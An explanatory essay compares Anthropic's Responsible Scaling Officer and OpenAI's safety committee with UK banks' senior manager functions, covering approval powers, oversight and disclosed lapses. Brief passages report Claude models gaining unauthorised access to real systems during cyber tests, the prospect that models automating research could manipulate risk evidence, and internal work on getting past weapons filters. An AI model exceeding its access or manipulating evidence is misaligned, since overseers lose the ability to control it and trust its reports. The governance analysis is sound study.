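# Responsible officers at AI developers compared with regulated senior manager functions

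## What is a responsible officer at an AI developer, and what is a senior manager function at a bank?

A responsible officer at an AI developer is a person the company names to carry out its safety policy. A senior manager function is a job at a UK financial firm that nobody may take up without a regulator's approval. Both arrangements assign to a named person a duty that would otherwise belong to the whole organisation. An AI company creates, fills and supervises the post on its own authority, whereas a UK bank's regulator can refuse a candidate and can later fine an approved manager or bar them from the industry.

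### Safety frameworks and the people named to run them

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks in almost any field. This breadth makes them dangerous, because a model that can help a chemist can also help someone with much less training make a weapon. In 2023 neither the United States nor Britain required developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, and the companies began writing their own rules.

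A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the AI governance group GovAI. Anthropic's first policy set thresholds based on dangerous abilities that a future model might have, described the protections each would call for, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

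In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the reason for a company to bind itself in public as a "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that adopts a precaution attracts recruits and customers who care about it, and its rivals then feel pressure to match it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice swayed them. This is the company's own account of its motives, and companies can also influence each other to lower their standards. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and when Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that others would treat the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

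A policy built on thresholds needs somebody to decide whether a model has reached one, and the answer is often unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had committed in its 2023 policy to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for implementing the policy. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and chief technology officer. Under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, the RSO and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety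 and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety.

### What the 2013 Commission found in the banks

Britain's rules on named responsibility in banking followed the 2008 financial crisis, in which the state rescued several large banks at a cash cost that peaked at £133 billion, or more than £2,000 for every person in the country. It then emerged that traders had been rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used to price loans and contracts around the world. Parliament responded in July 2012 by setting up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of five MPs and five members of the House of Lords. Its chairman, the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie, said in UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013) that a lack of personal responsibility had been commonplace throughout the industry.

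*Changing banking for good* (2013), the final report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, explains how senior bankers had escaped blame. Many pleaded ignorance, and regulators had little hope of punishing executives for misconduct they had never seen. The Commission suspected that some had kept their distance from the front line on purpose. Those who could not plead ignorance pointed to collective decisions. If a whole committee had approved a product or strategy, no single member was squarely at fault. The Commission called this the Murder on the Orient Express defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together. It wrote of an "accountability firewall" that regulators had rarely been able to get through.

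The UK's earlier system for vetting senior bankers was the Approved Persons Regime, and its failure shaped the rules that followed. Regulators approved people for influential posts, but nobody had to record which parts of the bank each person answered for. When something went wrong, the regulator therefore could not identify a particular duty that any of them had neglected. The system also missed many of those involved in the LIBOR scandal, because they did not hold posts that needed approval. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), Lord Turnbull, who had sat on the Commission, said that the old regime only controlled entry to senior posts and sometimes failed even at that. His example was the Reverend Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister who had become chairman of the Co-operative Bank. By his count, regulators had fined one senior banker over the crisis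 and taken no action against any chief executive.

That tally is the most concrete evidence for the diagnosis. It does not prove that more executives deserved punishment, but it fits the Commission's view that the rules gave regulators very little basis for acting against them. The Commission also blamed implicit taxpayer guarantees, pay that rewarded short-term gains, and regulators who had checked compliance with detailed rules and missed the large risks. It said that a new regime for individuals could not by itself solve the problem of banking standards.

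Its remedy was to assign every key activity and every key risk in a bank to a specific senior person, who would formally accept the responsibility. Boards and committees could go on making decisions, and managers could go on delegating tasks, but the named person would remain responsible. As the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards put it, "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Several of its detailed proposals guarded against names that existed only on paper:

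- the formal allocation of duties should match who really held power in the bank;
- a senior person should not report to anybody in the UK organisation who was not also a senior person;
- anyone giving up a responsibility should write a handover certificate for their successor, which the regulators could read.

The Commission left the choice of management structure to the banks because it thought a regulator should insist only that somebody answers for each part of a bank.

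### The Senior Managers Regime in outline

Ministers accepted the main recommendations, and Parliament passed the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act in December 2013. The Commission's "Senior Persons" became senior managers, and the lighter scheme it had proposed for other staff who could do serious harm became the Certification Regime, under which firms, rather than the regulator, vet them. The Commission also wanted senior people to have to prove, after a failure in their area, that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. The Bank of England (2013) welcomed the regime but warned that regulators would have to record responsibilities carefully and respect human rights in enforcing them. Parliament enacted the reversed burden of proof, but in 2016 replaced it with a duty under which the regulator has to prove its case.

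Two regulators run the regime, and banks answer to both. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The PRA approves appointments to most of a bank's senior posts, with the FCA's consent, while the FCA alone approves some others, such as the head of compliance.

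The regime started for banks, building societies and credit unions in March 2016. The regulators extended it to insurers in December 2018 and to firms that only the FCA regulates in December 2019, as the FCA sets out in *Senior Managers Regime*. The newly covered firms vary widely, so the FCA sorts those it alone regulates into three categories and sets the strictest requirements for the largest and most complex.

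Each senior manager function (SMF) has a number. SMF1 is the chief executive, SMF4 the chief risk officer and SMF10 the chair of the board's risk committee. Others cover the chair of the board, the head of internal audit, the person in charge of operations and technology, and the officer who reports suspected money laundering. SMF18 covers people who run an important part of a firm without holding one of the standard titles. A function is a job, so one person can hold more than one. Holders do not have to be directors, and heads of compliance often are not.

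In addition to the responsibilities inherent in each role, the regulators publish a list of prescribed responsibilities that a firm must divide among its senior managers. Each senior manager has a signed statement of responsibilities, filed with the regulator, that records what they are accountable for. They may delegate the work, and in a large bank must, but they remain accountable for it. These rules close a gap in the old regime, under which people were approved without a defined duty.

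The UK government consulted between July and October 2025 on removing the Certification Regime from statute and letting regulators reduce the number of functions that need advance approval, according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. It said it would maintain individual accountability.

### Points of comparison

The table below uses Anthropic's RSO as the example of a responsible officer, because Anthropic was the first to create such a post and has published its duties in detail. Other developers have different arrangements.

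| Point | Responsible officer (Anthropic's RSO) | Senior manager function (UK bank) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the holder | The company alone | The bank, but a regulator must approve the choice |
| Where the duties are written | In the company's own policy | In a signed statement filed with the regulator |
| What standard of conduct applies | The duties listed in the policy | Reasonable steps, conduct rules and a fitness test |
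| Who must be told of problems | The company's board and trustees | The FCA or PRA |
| What happens after a failure | Whatever the company decides | A possible fine, restriction or ban |

The two roles differ in whether anyone outside the company has a say in who is appointed. Anthropic designates a member of its own staff as its responsible officer. A bank also picks its own candidate, but it must gather references covering six years, run a criminal records check and show the regulator why it thinks the person is fit and proper, meaning honest, competent and financially sound. The rules on removal matter as much, because an officer who can lose the post for giving unwelcome advice has a reason to keep quiet. The 2013 Commission recommended that a bank should need the agreement of its non-executive directors, who sit on the board without managing the business, before dismissing its heads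 of risk, compliance or internal audit.

Who can change an officer's duties depends on where they are written. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework and has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the RSO propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors. There are good reasons to revise the policy often, since the technology moves quickly and early drafts contained mistakes. But this process also means that the RSO helps write the duties against which the company judges the RSO's work. A senior manager at a bank and their employer can also redraft a statement of responsibilities, but they have to give the regulator the new version and cannot change the regulator's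 underlying rules.

The policy lists tasks for the RSO, such as approving decisions about models and overseeing resources, but sets no separate standard for how well a person must perform them. When a breach occurs, senior managers are judged on whether they took reasonable steps to prevent or stop it, meaning the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Their firm must also reassess their fitness at least once a year, whereas under the old regime approval happened only once.

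Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the policy to the RSO or to an executive outside the RSO's line of command, and the company has committed to telling the board promptly about any confirmed breach that carries a material safety risk. Telling the public is optional. Some outside reporting is mandatory, such as the regular summaries of catastrophic risk required by California's frontier AI law, SB 53, but that obligation falls on the company. In UK finance, the individual has an obligation as well. The conduct rules require senior managers personally to disclose anything of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice, whether or not their employer wants it disclosed.

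The two roles differ most in what happens to the person after a lapse. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy that listed several lapses. It had finished one round of model tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and began to track the gaps. It deserves some credit for publishing the list, and none of the lapses looks grave. Still, the company set the deadline, missed it, assessed the harm and moved the deadline itself. When a bank breaks a regulator's requirement, the regulator assesses the harm and can then consider whether the senior manager responsible for the area should pay a fine or leave the industry.

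## What can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and who checks the officer?

Anthropic's RSO and chief executive jointly make the final decisions on the company's risk assessments and the plans that depend on them. The board of directors and the LTBT usually learn of a decision after it is made. Employees can report a suspected breach to someone other than the RSO. Outside reviewers examine parts of the process and can comment on it, but they cannot stop a release.

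### Six duties

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the RSO has six listed duties, and Anthropic leaves room for others:

- proposing updates to the policy when it needs them;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
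- overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- receiving reports of possible noncompliance and dealing with them;
- making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The officer's power to approve decisions makes the post important. The power to interpret the policy is broader than it may seem, because Anthropic has written many of its rules in general terms. For example, one threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and someone has to decide how much help is significant.

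The threshold for automated AI research is harder to apply, and Anthropic concedes that it has been difficult to turn into a workable test. Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double the rate the company would expect, or has ever seen sustained, without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady overall pace does not count, even if AI tools are making research much faster than it would otherwise be. Informed people could disagree about whether a given model meets the threshold, and under the policy the RSO decides.

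The RSO also receives complaints that someone has broken the policy. An officer who reads a clause loosely when approving a decision will probably read it the same way when a colleague objects, so it matters that colleagues can complain to somebody else. The RSO oversees resources but has no required level to enforce. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

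### How a Risk Report gets approved

The RSO's main formal decision concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic has to describe the dangers, the tests it ran and the protections in place, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risks.

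Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then criticise it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with the internal feedback and any external feedback that has arrived. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the LTBT with their decision and the internal feedback, so directors and trustees see colleagues' objections once the approval has already happened.

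The procedure changes when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with its competitors. Suppose it found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but that rival models already offered the same help. Releasing it might add little danger, even though the total danger from all the models was high. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the RSO cannot approve the report alone, and the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve it. If the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and rests its case partly on such a comparison, it must also set out how its protections compare with its rivals' and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

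A stricter rule makes sense here, because "others are doing it too" is an easy excuse for a company racing its competitors. The rule's weakness is that Anthropic has not specified who decides whether the comparison played a major or minor role. In practice, the people who write and approve the report make the first judgement, and the board and trustees could challenge it only after receiving the approved version.

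Risk Reports do not accompany each new model, so Anthropic can release a model between reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks the company has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, but the steps for approving a Risk Report do not apply to that analysis. The check on such a release is the RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions. Williams and Freund proposed that Anthropic require the board to sign off before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They thought this would be a relatively small burden.

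In a section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment of the risk that Anthropic's models might act against human wishes in high-stakes settings. A model can read a long document quickly and may notice errors that people miss. But Anthropic warns in its policy that, once AI can automate research, models may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Claude's review therefore cannot replace an independent one.

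### Employees, directors and trustees as checks

Anthropic employees can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. If the complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a board member. The company commits to investigating promptly, documenting its findings and protecting the person who reported. It also updates the board every quarter on all reports of possible noncompliance, including those it could not substantiate. The quarterly update is the most useful of these rules for checking the RSO, because directors learn of complaints even if they are dismissed.

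In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised procedure for reporting noncompliance, which it had introduced internally the month before. The revision added reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might breach the policy. Non-disparagement clauses forbid people to criticise an employer, and Anthropic also promises not to use them to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

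Employees can check the RSO's decisions only if they know what the RSO has approved. Anthropic gives the full, unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance. Before July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance was supposed to receive the full version, but the company restricted access because some material was highly sensitive and its workforce was growing. Two hundred is still a large number of readers for a confidential document, and any of them can object that the public version hides too much.

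Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the LTBT as a group of experts with the power, over time, to elect a majority of the company's directors. They advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, so theirs is an insider's account of the design. Under the safety policy, the trustees receive regular briefings on model training, tests, protections and risk analyses. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them the power to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The trustees also contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards its public mission.

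The trustees have no direct power over the RSO. They influence the post through the directors they elect, who supervise the chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, the LTBT can generally elect and remove a class of directors who will make up a majority of the board. In most other shareholder votes, a company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT. He regards the trust as a good governance body but not as an AI safety body.

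The trust's independence also depends on who serves on it and where they work afterward. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had announced as a trustee, became the company's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a trustee who might later work there has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected any of the trust's decisions.

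### What outside reviewers can examine

Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside party to check whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The review does not cover what Anthropic calls "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the RSO had approved a Risk Report after collecting internal feedback, without asking whether a careful person would have approved it. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the result.

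An external review of a Risk Report goes deeper. The reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risks. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic must complete such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can find that the public version omits that much. Otherwise, a review takes place only if the company chooses to have one or the trustees request one, and the trustees may ask for a private review.

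The external reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their formal findings can therefore arrive after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the trustees consider a report, and may later require this.

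*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an example of outside scrutiny on weaker terms. The reviewers work for METR, an organisation that evaluates what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they are. They examined one part of the August 2026 report, had no evidence beyond the company's internal version of it, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments but kept all their conclusions. The veto was still a weakness, because the public might never learn of a review that the company had blocked.

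Jurkovic and colleagues expected the terms to be different in future. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees. They could see how the RSO reaches a decision, which they could not learn from the finished report alone.

### Lapses that Anthropic has disclosed

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic listed two more shortfalls besides the round of tests that finished three days late and the tests that lacked basic techniques. One was that it had replaced, without first amending the policy, the placeholder tasks the policy named for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better and the policy's wording was ambiguous.

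The remaining shortfall concerned a safety margin. Anthropic was supposed to test models so that it would detect a dangerous ability well before it emerged, with a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In one area its tests were not designed to establish that buffer, and the company relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance. It introduced the more flexible policy the same day, replacing the sixfold buffer with a less specific requirement. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since nobody then had a reliable way of predicting such margins. But, as with the missed deadline, the company responded by relaxing the rule, and its account does not attribute any of the four shortfalls to an individual.

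A more serious gap emerged in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 11 months for exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). These automatic filters block dangerous requests and answers, and Anthropic's policy commits it to maintaining them as one of its main protections against weapons misuse. The policy allows such deviations as long as Anthropic tracks and reports the important ones, and it did report this one. Even so, the RSO is responsible for overseeing implementation, and the gap lasted most of a year. The company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Separately, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, the company planned an independent review by METR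 (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

### From fixed commitments to published goals

Anthropic modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It announced the policy alongside its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it warned that its commitments were a best guess and would need rapid revision, unlike the relatively stable laboratory rules. The Responsible Scaling Officer's job was to help the company keep a set of fairly specific promises.

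Version 2.0, in October 2024, expanded the RSO's duties and shifted more of the judgement to executives. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic also introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with internal criticism and comments from outside experts. As late as version 2.2, in May 2025, it still promised that if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels.

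Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite released in February, replaced many fixed commitments with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety targets that the company describes as "public goals" rather than hard commitments. It kept some promises that do not depend on what rivals do, including existing protections against weapons misuse. Under earlier versions, the RSO mainly judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards required beyond it were ready. The role remains, but the RSO must now judge whether an overall argument about risks and benefits is good enough.

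One of the roadmap's goals, for example, was to develop an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's weapons filters that would match or beat the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and expressed moderate confidence in meeting it. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reported that it had built an automated system, compared it with bounties held between April and September 2026, and completed the goal in October. The goal was demanding and specific, and Anthropic met it early, but Anthropic also chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result.

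Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. It argues that the danger depends on all developers, so if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also found that detailed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. According to Williams and Freund, it believed that the old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. That pressure would have been strongest on the RSO and the chief executive, who had to make the determination. Anthropic presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

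Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they pointed out that the old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not maintain similar ones. They preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. But they also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and concluded that for now it would be "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He identified flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

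A more flexible policy makes it more important who the RSO is, because a general standard depends on the judgement and independence of the person who applies it. A fixed rule can restrain a weak officer, since colleagues and outsiders can see when the company has broken it.

### The people who have held the post

Both RSOs Anthropic has publicly named, McCandlish and then Kaplan, are co-founders who have held the post alongside another senior job. A senior scientist can understand the tests without relying on someone else's summary, and a co-founder is better placed than a junior compliance manager to tell the chief executive that a model is not ready.

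The same facts create a conflict of interest. An RSO who also leads the company's science or technology helps to produce the models the RSO must approve, and a delay would hold up their own work. Co-founders also have a personal stake in the company's success. If Anthropic completes its share sale as planned, all seven co-founders, including Kaplan and McCandlish, will initially belong to the company that holds 50.1% of the vote. An RSO who shares that control would be hard to pressure, but also hard for ordinary shareholders to hold to account.

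### What the policy leaves open

Anthropic's policy has no rule on who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them or how long the appointment lasts. It does not bar the RSO from holding another job, or require the board or the LTBT to agree before the chief executive replaces an RSO. A dismissed RSO would have the same protection as any employee who reports a breach, which may not cover losing the post over a disagreement about risk.

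The policy also does not settle whether the RSO can block a release that the chief executive wants. Its wording supports a veto, because the two make the determination together and a duty to approve decisions would mean little if the RSO could not refuse. But the RSO works for a company that the chief executive runs, and no provision sends a disagreement between them to the board. The directors could still intervene if they heard about it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form lets the board weigh harm to the public against shareholders' interests when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a particular system. But the policy requires the two executives to report their decision, and an RSO who objected and then gave way would appear in that report simply as having approved.

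Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic will hold models back when its chief executive favours caution, but it does not show what would happen if the RSO wanted to stop and the chief executive did not.

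The policy is equally vague about what happens if the RSO fails. If an investigation confirms a breach, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which could mean anything from clarifying a procedure to dismissing someone. The policy sets no penalty for approving a poor risk assessment and does not address indemnification, the company's promise to pay its officers' legal costs or liabilities. A departing RSO has no duty to write a handover note like the certificate the 2013 Commission wanted from senior bankers, so a successor could inherit an unresolved problem with no record of who knew about it.

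## Who answers for safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers?

At OpenAI, several groups share the work that Anthropic gives to its RSO. A panel of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, can halt a release. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained promises from OpenAI to preserve that power. These promises give the SSC firmer legal backing than any other developer's safety committee has. They bind the nonprofit parent but do not make any committee member or executive personally answerable. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) have relied on internal councils or senior staff.

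### How OpenAI divides the decision

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that makes ChatGPT. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. When it took this form in October 2025, the Foundation's share was about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation has control regardless of the size of its stake because it holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the business's directors.

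OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, can approve or reject the recommendation, and the SSC oversees the result. OpenAI's safety specialists therefore only advise, whereas Anthropic's RSO shares the final decision with the chief executive.

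In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's section on responsibility for risk assigns that responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU, where its board also oversees risk.

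Individual posts appear only in the rules for changing the document. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five post-holders may propose updates:

- the Head of Safety Systems;
- the Head of Preparedness;
- the Chief Information Security Officer;
- the Chief Compliance Officer;
- the General Counsel.

OpenAI's legal team runs the process. It presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board for oversight, and the company publishes them within 30 days. All five post-holders may suggest improvements, but none is required to identify when they are needed.

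When OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who criticised OpenAI's restructuring, considers the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. OpenAI promises in the *Preparedness Framework* to work with outside evaluators, but says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* only that it "may" seek outside input. This matters because OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for breaching the weaker document. The campaigners also found the *Preparedness Framework* out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had not revised it to reflect the new corporate structure or the SSC's power to halt a release.

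### Who sits on the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In November 2025 it had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee in 2024, which observers took as a sign of greater independence.

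The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversee the company's staff but are not part of its management, and the chief executive cannot dismiss them. This independence is the SSC's clearest advantage over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whose manager is one of the people the RSO may need to refuse. However, the SSC's members are part-time directors who depend on the company for information about its models, while an RSO works inside the company every day and can see problems that nobody has reported.

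In February 2025, before the attorneys general became involved, OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that the SSC could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed authority the committee already had. Before the agreements, though, OpenAI's board could have taken that authority away without telling anyone outside the company.

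### What the attorneys general can enforce

State attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because American states supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so its beneficiaries are everyone. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened.

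Jennings then issued a formal statement that she did not object, on condition that OpenAI accept a list of commitments. Bonta recorded similar terms in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The terms that matter most for safety are these:

- the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it;
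- the Foundation and the business sign a contract that gives the SSC an effective right to approve the business's actions on safety and security, and Bonta receives a copy;
- on safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests;
- the SSC's chair does not sit on the business's board but can attend all its meetings and sees the information its directors receive;
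- within a year, at least one more Foundation director must stay off the business's board.

The words about thresholds let the SSC refuse a model because it thinks the company's framework missed something. Without them, executives could answer the committee's objection by pointing out that the model had passed every test in the framework. Anthropic's safety policy does not explicitly give its board or trustees the same power over an ordinary release.

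California's attorney general can enforce the state's agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit, legally named OpenAI, Inc., in the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both parties accept. The agreement ends only if both consent, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, whereas Anthropic can amend its own safety policy. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a weakening of its rights over the business, and the attorney general can hire experts to examine such a deal at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement sets no fine, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach.

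Jennings made the Delaware commitments a condition of her decision not to object, and she also has a general power to act for a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom" when the public interest calls for it. Inside OpenAI, the Foundation could enforce its contract against the business or replace the business's directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both, so those directors would be enforcing the contract against a company they help to run.

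The agreement protects the SSC's power to refuse a model but contains no test of when it should do so. Bonta would have a strong case if OpenAI abolished the SSC or hid a model from it, but a much weaker one if the SSC examined a dangerous model and carelessly let it through. He could then argue that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law, but these are general duties that apply to directors of many kinds of organisation.

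The agreement also does not make any individual a party. It names Kolter as the SSC's first chair under the new structure, but neither he nor Altman makes any promise to the state in it. The committee's members do not need approval from either attorney general, and the agreement gives neither the power to ban them. A public official can defend OpenAI's committee, but no regulator supervises its members as one would at a UK bank.

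### Whether the committee uses its power

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, doubted from the start that the Foundation would stand up to the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted him calling the Foundation's control of the company "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values. Kolter would not say at the time whether the SSC had ever held up a model, saying its work was confidential.

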